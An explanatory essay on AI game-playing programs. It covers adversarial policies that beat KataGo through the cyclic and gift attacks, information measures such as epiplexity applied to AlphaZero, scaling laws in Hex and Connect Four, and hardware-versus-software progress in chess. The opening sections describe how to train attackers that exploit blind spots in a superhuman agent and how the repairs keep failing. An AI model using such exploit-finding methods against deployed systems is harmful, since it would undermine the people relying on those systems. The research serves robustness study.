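Idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested how far this holds for a real program. They trained an *adversarial policy*, a player whose only purpose is to beat one particular opponent, against a frozen copy of KataGo.

The adversary learned by an AlphaZero-style method, except that it trained only on its own moves and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played against early, weak versions of KataGo that did not use search, then moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

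The first adversary got KataGo's raw network to pass too early, and a simple rule about passing stopped it completely. The researchers then attacked the repaired program and found a better method, the *cyclic attack*. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. The win probability from KataGo's value output usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

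| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the cyclic adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo is already well above the best humans at 4,096 simulations per move, and 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary used 600 per move. Training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but it plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

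People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 simulations a move. But with further training, the adversary learned variants of the attack that worked again.

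In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play.

| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Games lost |
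|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

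The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from capturing back.

The defences made attacks harder. The new cyclic attack on the nine-round defender won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 simulations. But Tseng and colleagues always found some attack that worked, often with a small fraction of the compute that had gone into the defended program. Defending against one known attack took little compute, while finding new attacks to train against took most of the effort. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders.

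### Is the training data or the network at fault?

Self-play could easily leave a weakness like this uncorrected. Suppose the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe. Both players use that network, so the one who could capture the ring gives the necessary moves a low probability, and the search rarely simulates them. The ring survives, its owner often wins, and the result reinforces the mistake. Tseng and colleagues suspect something like this, because a program that plays only an equal opponent with the same habits is unlikely to explore such positions.

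The rival explanation is the network's architecture. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that a convolutional network learns to judge whether a group is alive using a local rule that passes information from point to point and fails on large rings. All the programs known to be vulnerable at the time probably used convolution.

Tests on a vision transformer showed that the weakness doesn't require convolution, since the transformer was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks. It lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which both use convolution, lost 6.1% and 3.5% to the same adversary, so convolution could still make the weakness worse.

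In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues found evidence that a Go network's architecture affects how well it handles rings and ladders. They trained two networks on a million human games, one purely convolutional and one with some transformer layers. Starting from positions that already contained a ring, the convolutional network lost 70% of its games to the original adversary, and the mixed network lost 24%. The mixed network also predicted the outcome of ladders with 80% accuracy, compared with 59% for the convolutional network. However, Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's repairs had looked successful until someone trained a new adversary against them.

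Their result also complicates the case against self-play, because the convolutional network had learned only from human games and still lost most of the time. Human players rarely build large rings either, so the problem may be that such positions are missing from both human and self-play training data.

I think both explanations are partly right. Missing data explains why a superhuman program fails in these positions and why adding a few of them to the training data stops a known attack. But it doesn't explain why KataGo and the nine-round defender, after training on many rings, still failed on rings of a slightly different shape. These networks seem to have learned particular cases rather than the general idea, which amateurs learn easily.

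KataGo has since moved towards transformers. Its developers added experimental support for training them in May 2026, according to the release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), and had released transformer networks by August. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes these networks as significantly stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights. There appears to be no published test of them against a newly trained adversary, so it isn't known whether the cyclic weakness remains.

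## How short rules can yield large amounts of learned knowledge

AlphaZero generated every chess game it trained on, using only the rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) points out that those rules fit in a few hundred bytes and that a short program can carry out the training, yet the trained network has tens of millions of weights. At four bytes each, 20 million weights would take up 80 megabytes. The network's weights encode roughly what each piece is worth, when a king is in danger and which openings work, none of which is stated in the rules.

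Claude Shannon's information theory seems to rule out getting large amounts of knowledge from short rules. In his theory, a deterministic calculation can't increase the *entropy* of its input, which is the average number of bits needed to record it. Once DeepMind had fixed AlphaZero's program, only the *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator, was left to chance. If the seed is 64 random bits, the entropy of the trained weights is at most 64 bits, however long the training lasts.

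### A bound on the trained weights

Shannon's measure applies to random processes. For a single object, such as one file of weights, the usual measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints the object and then stops:

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

Here $U$ is a fixed programming language and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. Switching to another language changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short loop prints it. Almost every string of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

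Now take a program that contains the training code, the rules of chess, the seed and the number of training steps $t$. It sets the initial weights from the seed, trains by self-play for $t$ steps and prints the result, $\theta_t$. The shortest program that prints $\theta_t$ can't be longer than this one, so

$$K(\theta_t) \le |\text{code}| + |\text{seed}| + K(t) + c,$$

where the constant $c$ covers the instructions that join the parts together. Suppose the code and rules take 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. The seed adds 64 bits, and AlphaZero's 700,000 steps add about 20, plus a few to mark where the number ends. The total is still about 800,000 bits, compared with 640 million in the file of weights. Training for twice as long would raise it by about one bit.

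DeepMind's training run used thousands of chips, and the network's exact weights depended partly on which chip finished first. Reproducing those weights would require a record of the timings. But one machine could do the same work in a fixed order, much more slowly, and should produce a network about as strong.

The bound on the network's Kolmogorov complexity is correct, but it doesn't measure how well the network plays. A bug that made AlphaZero try to lose would barely change the bound. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, which matters when a player has only a minute per move. A short program can play perfect chess by searching every line to the end of the game, but it couldn't choose its first move in any practical amount of time.

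### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett addressed this gap between length and time in *Logical depth and physical complexity* (1992), an essay first published in 1988. An object's *logical depth* is roughly the time its shortest description takes to produce it. In one common version,

$$\text{depth}_s(x) = \min\{\text{time}(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| \le K(x) + s\}.$$

The logical depth of a string $x$ is the running time of the fastest program that prints $x$ and is at most $s$ bits longer than the shortest one. Without the allowance $s$, a program that is one bit shorter but runs a thousand times longer could determine the depth.

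A million zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. A million coin flips are shallow too, because their shortest program contains them and copies them out. A course from Complexity Explorer explains that this fits the intuition that neither object has a long history. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, because the short program that produces them has to play 44 million games. A program that contains all 640 million bits would run quickly, but it is far too long to count when measuring depth. Proving that the weights are deep would require ruling out every faster short program.

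Depth doesn't measure how much anyone could learn from an object. Suppose a program scrambles a short key a trillion times and then prints a million bits that look random. If there is no shortcut, the output is deep, but it contains no pattern that a learner could use.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information relative to an *observer*, meaning a learner with a limit on its computation. They consider programs that can calculate the probability of any possible data set, and generate samples, within $T$ steps. The best such program for some data $X$ is the one that gives the shortest total description:

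$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \bigl\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\bigr\}.$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to record the data with its help. For the winning program, these two terms have names:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)].$$

$S_T$ is the *epiplexity*, the structure the observer can extract from the data. $H_T$ is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to the observer.

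Suppose there are three candidate models for a million bits of data, with these invented lengths:

| Length of the model | Bits to record the data with it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| 20,000 | 700,000 | 720,000 |
| 200,000 | 650,000 | 850,000 |

The middle model gives the shortest total description, so the epiplexity is 20,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000 bits. The largest model predicts the data better, but describing it takes 180,000 more bits and saves only 50,000 bits in encoding the data.

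### Random bits, pseudorandom bits and Nim

For a million coin flips, no model does better than "every string is equally likely", which takes only a few bits to state, so the epiplexity is close to zero. The time-bounded entropy is about a million bits.

A *pseudorandom generator* is a better test. It stretches a short key into a long string that no fast program can reliably distinguish from coin flips. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. Assuming they do, Finzi and colleagues prove that for $n$ bits generated from a $k$-bit key, an observer limited to polynomial time has

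$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon < H(X) \le n + c, \qquad S(X) \le c + n\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tiny advantage a fast program can have in spotting the difference. A million bits made from a 256-bit key have a Shannon entropy of only 256 bits, but this observer can't predict them and has almost nothing to learn from them. So a deterministic calculation can create information for a limited observer, though in this case it is all noise.

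A game with simple rules may also leave very little to learn through self-play, as Nim does. Two players take turns removing one or more stones from any one pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, the player to move loses against perfect play exactly when every column has an even number of ones. With piles of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11), each column has two ones, so the player to move loses.

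In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 write the weights of small networks from the rules of several games, without any training. The network for Nim with three piles of up to seven stones has 4,323 weights and plays optimally in all 512 positions without storing an answer for any of them. A network with 20 million weights, trained on Nim for a year, would have nothing more to learn about winning than the short rule the small network computes, so a large network isn't evidence of a large amount of knowledge.

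The network might not learn the rule, because each column of ones is a parity problem, which is very hard to learn by gradient descent. It might memorise positions instead.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the models. Storing a network's weights directly would overstate how much it has learned, especially when a large network has trained on little data. They instead describe the training process that produced the weights.

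Their simpler estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If $P_i$ is the network before it trains on example $Z_i$, and $P_M$ is the final network, then

$$S \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \bigl(\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i) - \log_2 1/P_M(Z_i)\bigr).$$

Suppose the loss is 6 bits per token (one unit of text) over the first million tokens, 4 over the second million, and 3 over the third and fourth. The estimate adds up the excess over the final loss of 3, which gives $3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4$ million bits. The estimate is small for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and for a simple repeating pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large when the loss declines steadily over a long period.

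This estimate isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the identity behind it doesn't hold for programs with a time limit. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) details a second method, which gives a valid description of a network. A student network repeatedly generates candidate training examples, and a short message records which one a better-trained teacher would accept. Anyone with the student's initial weights, the learning rule, the seed, the number of steps and these messages can repeat the training and recover the student exactly.

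That list is almost the same as the one in the bound on AlphaZero's weights, differing mainly in the messages, which bring in outside information. A self-play program needs no such messages because it generates its own training data, but recovering its weights requires repeating all the self-play.

In Finzi and colleagues' tests, the area under the loss curve usually gave an estimate several times larger than the second method did. The two methods mostly ranked data sets in the same order, so the simpler loss-curve method is more useful for comparing data sets than for estimating absolute amounts.

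### Cellular automata and the order of chess games

Finzi and colleagues tested whether similar short programs can produce very different amounts of structure. They used *elementary cellular automata*, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify the rule. Transformers had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

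With rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict the result, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the output was all entropy, with no structure to learn. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. All three data sets came from the same number of steps of equally short rules, so the amount of computation alone doesn't determine how much there is to learn.

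The chess experiment used human games from Lichess and changed only the order in which the network received each game. One version listed the moves and then the final position. The other gave the final position first and then the moves. In Shannon's theory the order makes no difference to the total information, because

$$H(X) + H(Y \mid X) = H(Y) + H(X \mid Y).$$

The two tasks are quite different for a limited learner. It can work out the final position by applying the moves in order, but to predict the moves from the final position, it must infer how the game could have got there. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers with 1 million to 160 million weights on about 5 billion tokens. Putting the position first raised both the loss and the epiplexity. The gap disappeared at small compute budgets, where the networks probably learned only surface statistics that both versions share.

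They then further trained networks with 10 million weights on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. On difficult puzzles, networks trained on the two orders did about equally well. At sorting positions into nine classes by Stockfish's evaluation, the network that had seen the position first was clearly more accurate, which fits the idea that it had learned more about the board. But the experiment compares only two orders, and any other difference between them could also explain the result.

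In a comparison of 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. Even in text, structure was only a tiny fraction of the information.

### What this means for credit

The rules of chess determine the result of perfect play from every position. Computation makes some of that knowledge available to a player with little time. Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero's network this way, arguing that running the program produced the information in the network's weights, but that an observer with unlimited computation would need only a short description of perfect play.

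The rules take up only a few hundred bytes, but the 80 megabytes of weights depend on them as well as on computation. If DeepMind had used the rules of shogi instead, almost every weight would have been different, and without computation the weights would have stayed random. As with Lewontin's bricks and mortar, the size of each contribution doesn't show its share of the result.

The length of a system's rules and settings is also a poor measure of what its designers contributed, because good settings take a lot of computation to find. The settings that Chen and colleagues tuned for AlphaGo's search take up only a few bytes, but they made it stronger, and finding them took a great many test games.

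A network can't store the right answer for every position, so the learner's inductive bias affects which knowledge the network keeps. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games, and differences in architecture led to gaps of hundreds of Elo points between them. McGrath and colleagues found that the random starting point of training was enough to change AlphaZero's preferred reply in the Ruy Lopez.

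Training may also favour simple solutions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a connection between small weights and short programs for a type of transformer whose nonzero weights can't be arbitrarily small. If the total size of the weights is small, few of them can be nonzero, so a short program can list them and run the network. AlphaGo Zero's loss penalises large weights, which may have encouraged simpler solutions. But the proof doesn't cover its convolutional network, and a penalty doesn't guarantee that training will find the simplest network.

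### How much depends on the observer

The most serious objection to epiplexity is that it changes with the observer, and more computation doesn't always increase it. Finzi and colleagues showed this in another experiment with rule 54, run for 64 steps. Some transformers predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row. At low compute budgets, predicting directly worked better, and epiplexity rose with compute as the networks learned more of the recurring patterns. Above a certain budget, writing out the intermediate rows suddenly worked better, and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because those networks had learned the simple rule itself.

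An observer with enough time to repeat AlphaZero's whole self-play run before every prediction would need only the short training program, so the 80 megabytes of weights would no longer count as structure. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated market crises, whose epiplexity can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code. Any figure for how much AlphaZero knows therefore has to be given with the observer's time limit and what the observer already has.

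The kind of program allowed matters too, as Garrido Merchán's networks illustrate. Each one combines general rules with a table of exceptions:

| Game | Positions | Exceptions stored |
|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles | 512 | 0 |
| Connect Four, 4 × 5 board | 104,399 | 751 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 |
| Wythoff's game, two piles | 64 | 57 |
| King and rook against king | 175,168 | One per position |

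Wythoff's game is like two-pile Nim, except that a player may also take the same number of stones from both piles. A short formula based on the golden ratio gives the losing positions, and an ordinary program could apply it in a few lines. No fixed network of the permitted kind can calculate the formula for piles of every size, so Claude stored almost the whole game as a table.

The chess ending was even harder to compress. Without a table, Claude's network found 84.9% of one-move checkmates but won only 0.57% of complete games against the most stubborn defence. Human beginners learn to win this ending with a few rules of thumb and some looking ahead. The network may need such a long table mainly because it chooses moves without any search. These sizes also come from particular constructions, and smaller ones may exist.

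Finzi and colleagues intend their measure to depend on the observer, because what counts as random depends on how much computation is available. This dependence is reasonable when comparing data sets for the same learner. It is less helpful for deciding how much of a program's knowledge comes from each ingredient, because changing the network or the compute budget also changes the measure.

High epiplexity doesn't guarantee useful knowledge. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested the connection by training a small language model on each of five kinds of text. Epiplexity correlated strongly with average accuracy on new tasks ($r = 0.88$, $p = 0.05$), but five data points are weak evidence. When they used epiplexity to choose training data for a model with 1.3 billion weights, its accuracy was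 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing method and 42.2% with no selection.

The theory is also far from explaining a network as large as AlphaZero's. Finzi and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the growth they can guarantee is only logarithmic in the size of the data. Nim has a short, fast rule for perfect play, and no one has proved that chess on the usual board lacks one.

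Finzi and colleagues didn't measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's games. Measuring it with Qiu and colleagues' method would raise a further problem, because the method's total never falls during training, even when the network forgets something. For AlphaGo Zero, the total would include what the network learned about the corner sequences that it later dropped.

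## Training compute and network size

AlphaZero used computation to turn the short rules of chess into a large store of knowledge, but a single trained program isn't enough to determine how much weaker it would have been with half as much computation. That requires many training runs of different sizes, which take a great deal of computation in chess and Go. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, therefore used Hex, which can be played on a board of any size.

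### The compute frontier in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, varying network depth, network width and training length. Jones saved each network at intervals during training, producing about 2,800 snapshots, and every pair from the same board size played 1,024 games. All the training took only about 500 GPU-hours. Jones set perfect play as zero on the Elo scale, since MoHex plays perfectly at these board sizes and the best models matched it.

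In each run the rating rises from random play and then levels off. The *compute frontier* is the best rating that any run reached with a given amount of training compute. Between random and perfect play it is close to a straight line:

$$\text{Elo} \approx 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,b - 4400,$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and $b$ is the length of the board's side. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 500 Elo. Each extra row and column costs 430 Elo, and making up for that takes $10^{430/510} \approx 7$ times as much compute. Perfect play on a 9 × 9 board needs $7^6$, or about 118,000, times as much compute as on a 3 × 3 board. A line fitted only to the smaller boards also predicted the frontier on the larger ones, and the predictions improved with each board added to the fit.

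Jones summarizes the slope as a player with twice its opponent's compute winning about two games in three. The slope is 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, or about 150 per doubling, which gives a slightly higher expected score of 0.70. A slope of 400 would give exactly two in three, as in a toy model where each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses 400 Elo per tenfold increase as its benchmark for independent random attempts.

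Jones wonders whether training in Hex amounts to collecting a pool of strategies in proportion to compute, but admits that the agreement with the toy model may be luck. The agreement is also not very close: when Jones rated every player against one strong opponent instead of against all the others, the slope was about 600.

### Exchanging training for search

Those ratings all come from players that searched 64 positions per move. Jones then varied the search from 1 position to 512 and looked for combinations of training and search that gave equal strength on the 9 × 9 board. A player with ten times as much training compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much test-time compute to play equally well, down to the minimum search of one position.

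Suppose one player has trained with $10^{15}$ operations and searches 180 positions per move. A network large enough for perfect play on this board needs about 500,000 operations per position, so each move takes 90 million operations. A second player has a network of the same size but trained with $10^{16}$ operations. Under Jones's trade-off between training and search, it plays equally well with 6 million operations per move, or 12 positions. It used $9 \times 10^{15}$ more operations in training and saves 84 million on each move, so the savings equal the extra training after about 107 million moves.

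Jones had expected improving play at test time to take much less compute than improving it through training. The totals do differ greatly, yet multiplying one kind of compute by some factor makes up for cutting the other by a similar factor. Jones suggests this is because a search only has to improve one move, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

The exchange rate also affects the result of an ablation. If the rate and the frontier's slope stayed constant down to no search, removing search would lower the first player's rating by about 980 Elo and the second's by about 470, even though the two players are equally strong. The rate is unlikely to be the same in other games or over much wider ranges, since each further tenfold increase in search added less playing strength than the one before in Braun's chess system.

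### How large the network should be

Someone with a fixed compute budget can train a large network on few games or a small one on many. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied this choice in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players rotate a quarter of the board after each move and try to line up five pieces. They trained AlphaZero agents with simple fully connected networks of many sizes, six times each, and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

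They describe each player by a strength $\gamma$, where the expected score of player $i$ against player $j$ is $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$. Elo is $400 \log_{10} \gamma$, so a straight line in Elo against the logarithm of compute is a power law in strength. With $N$ for the number of weights, they found

$$\gamma \propto N^{0.88} \ \text{(training until improvement stops)}, \qquad \gamma \propto C^{0.55} \ \text{(best size for each budget)}.$$

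The exponents for Pentago were almost identical. Combining the two laws gives the best size for a budget:

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{0.55/0.88} \approx C^{0.62}.$$

With ten times the compute, the network should be about 4.2 times larger and get about 2.4 times as much training. Making the best use of a compute budget also means stopping training long before the network has finished improving.

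An exponent of 0.55 means 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the slope Jones found in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why their slope is lower. The games differ, and Jones made networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width.

They then placed AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero on the same graph, using published estimates of training compute, and both networks fell far below the line. If the law applied to them, DeepMind could have produced stronger programs with the same compute by training networks up to a hundred times larger. DeepMind's training curves fit this idea, since their long, nearly flat ends suggest that the networks had little room left to improve.

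Neumann and Gros are cautious about this inference because Go, chess and shogi have much larger boards and more legal moves than their two games, and DeepMind used a different architecture, residual convolutional networks. They also tried a third game, Oware, in which players capture seeds from pits. The best network size for Oware grew only as $C^{0.49}$, which would still make DeepMind's networks too small, but by much less. That exponent is uncertain too, because the largest Oware networks did not train properly.

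The computation available during play also limits the benefit of a larger network. Every player in the main experiment ran 300 simulations per move, so larger networks used more computation per move. With a network a hundred times larger, AlphaZero might have examined only 800 positions a second instead of 80,000. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four players equal computation per move, larger networks still played better, but the advantage grew more slowly with size and eventually disappeared.

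In Braun's chess experiments, the gap between a small network and a large one depended on whether they were given equal simulations, time or arithmetic. A network 13 times smaller than the one it learned from was 291 Elo weaker when both ran 64 simulations. In equal time it could run 186 simulations, which narrowed the gap to 166 Elo. It drew level only with 850 simulations, which matched the larger network's arithmetic but ignored the time spent managing the search tree and moving data, as *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* explains. The larger network was therefore the better choice in that comparison when time was limited. However, a short test of going larger than the final network found no clear gain. *PureTD* (2026), which describes a self-taught backgammon program, recommends choosing the size of the network and the amount of search together.

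### Common and rare positions

Nobody has fully explained these power laws, but part of the explanation may be how often different board positions occur in the games. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted the positions in AlphaZero's games and found that the frequency of the $n$th most common position was roughly proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law.

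The branching of a game's moves is almost enough to produce this pattern. If every position has $b$ possible moves and players choose at random, there are $b^d$ positions after $d$ moves, and each comes up with probability $b^{-d}$. A position's rank is then around $b^d$, so its frequency is around one divided by its rank. Random games of Connect Four and Pentago gave roughly the same law, so it doesn't depend on skilled play.

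According to one theory of language models, networks learn common tasks first, and larger networks have room for rarer ones. Each increase in size adds tasks that matter less, which produces a power law between performance and network size. AlphaZero partly fits this theory. Its value estimates were most accurate in the most common positions, even though those come early in the game and take a conventional solver longest to work out. When Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the trained players chose their moves, the distribution of positions and the power law changed together, though not in the simple proportion that the theory predicts. The fit is also loose because board positions aren't separate tasks, and what a network learns in one helps in others.

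In Oware and checkers, larger networks performed better up to a certain size and worse beyond it. Both games remove pieces until few are left, so many games reach the same endings and some late positions become very common. The largest Oware networks evaluated late positions better than smaller networks did but opening positions worse, because they had partly forgotten what they learned about openings earlier in training. The loss in the openings outweighed the gain in the endings, since search can usually handle a simple ending without much help from the network. Neumann and Gros suspect that early positions are easier to forget because their values keep changing during training, while those of late positions stay fixed.

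### Hardware and software in chess and Go

The history of computer chess and Go covers a much wider range of compute than any of these experiments, but programmers were improving their methods all the while. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings and computing power for 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and 104 Go programs, mostly since 1990. They fitted a straight line to Elo against the logarithm of computing power:

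| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Elo per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Variation in ratings explained by computing power | 88% | 49% |

They conclude that everything else, including better algorithms, explains only 12% of the variation in chess. But the percentages measure how closely the programs follow the line, not how much of the progress came from hardware. Computing power in Go doubled about every year. At 246 Elo per tenfold increase, each doubling corresponds to about 74 Elo, while ratings rose by about 84 Elo a year. By this estimate, compute accounts for nearly 90% of the improvement in Go as well, though the estimate is rough because the two rates cover different periods. The figure of 49% is lower because Go programs with similar computing power differed widely in strength.

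The larger problem is that the fit includes only computing power, so its slope also includes the effect of any better algorithms that arrived at the same time. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by noting that engineers in these fields have shown experimentally that more computing power improves results. Those experiments don't establish an effect of 242 Elo.

Experiments that run newer engines at the speeds of older hardware separate the effects of software and hardware more directly. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ran Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with a handcrafted evaluation, at the speeds of older computers by limiting how many positions it could search. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeats the experiment with better speed estimates. Stockfish 8 would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a good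 home computer of 1997, while the programs people actually ran on home computers reached that level around 2006, so better software was worth about nine years of progress. Thompson and colleagues cite a similar finding, that a modern program could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 processor.

The same experiment shows that the value of hardware depends heavily on how much there already is. Each row below is a sixteen-fold cut:

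| Positions searched per move | Elo lost by Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| From 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 97 |
| From 1.1 million to 68,000 | 403 |
| From 68,000 to 4,300 | 899 |

These losses correspond to about 80, 330 and 750 Elo per tenfold change in compute. The historical average of 242 does not show this flattening, perhaps because better software kept letting programmers use faster machines in new ways.

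*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), also by hippke, ran the opposite test, matching Stockfish 3 from 2013 against Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the new one. A good home computer had become about 8 times faster in those years, which added 189 Elo to the old version. On equal hardware, Stockfish 13 was 379 Elo stronger on a public rating list and 631 Elo stronger in the developers' own tests, where versions of Stockfish play each other and differences tend to look larger.

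Hippke divides 189 by each of these gaps and concludes that hardware explains 30–50% of progress and software the rest. But the gaps already exclude hardware, so the improvement from the old version on the old computer to the new version on the new one is closer to $189 + 379 = 568$ Elo. Hardware accounts for a third of that, or 23% with the larger gap. Counting in doublings gives a similar answer, since a factor of 8 is three doublings and a factor of 32 is five. All the games were very fast, and the results may differ at longer time limits.

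The advantage of new software is even larger against older engines. *The future of computer chess* (syzygy, 2025), a forum thread, discusses a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network. Both ran on the same hardware, and Fruit lost heavily despite having a thousand times as much time. Hippke's attempt with Rebel 6, a 1990s engine, gave no measurement because Rebel lost all 1,000 games.

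Paul Christiano, whose request prompted the 2021 experiments, explained why the two kinds of swap can give different results. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* he divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Suppose a new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware to beat an old one, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to beat the new one. Software then looks 100 times better by the first test and 10,000 times better by the second. The extra factor of 100 is an interaction between software and hardware, produced by improvements that help only on fast machines.

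One reader objected that a test that runs a finished network on an old machine counts everything gained from its training compute as software progress. KataGo, running on a single processor core and evaluating one position per move, plays better than old Go programs could on large clusters, but training its network took hardware that didn't exist when those programs were new. The objection matters more for self-play programs like KataGo than for the versions of Stockfish in these tests that had no neural network, though Stockfish's developers also relied on modern computers to play test games.

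The regression attributes most of the improvement in chess to hardware, while the swaps attribute more than half to software. The results differ partly because Thompson and colleagues go back to 1957, whereas the Stockfish comparison covers eight recent years, when extra speed was worth less. The rest of the difference is mainly about how to divide credit between hardware and software when both improved together. The swaps are better evidence for the years they cover because they hold one of the two fixed while changing the other.

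### What a scaling law attributes

A scaling law has the same limitation in reverse. Jones's slope shows how much another tenfold increase in compute adds when the *recipe* (the learning algorithm, search and settings) stays fixed. It doesn't measure what the recipe contributes, including Jones's own change to the search that let it work with far fewer simulations. A better recipe shifts the whole curve. For instance, KataGo's fifty-fold saving is equivalent to about 1.7 tenfold increases in compute, which would be worth about 850 Elo at a fixed budget if the slope were as steep as in Hex.

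Recipes can also change the shape of the curve, so one that does better in a small run can do worse in a large one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-shaped curves to language models' performance as reinforcement learning compute increased. Some changes, such as a schedule that left fewer chips idle, only got a model to its ceiling sooner. Others raised the ceiling, such as calculating the model's final outputs more precisely, which increased it from 52% to 61% of problems solved.

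In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), one network writes small computer programs and a second learns to predict their output. The first is rewarded for programs that extend what the second has been learning. Neither network trains on human data, yet the second's predictions of real text, images and music improved as a power law in compute. Improvement was much slower when the second network trained on random programs in the same programming language. So the gain from added compute depended on how the system chose its data. The researchers used some real text and DNA to select the settings, so human data had a small influence.

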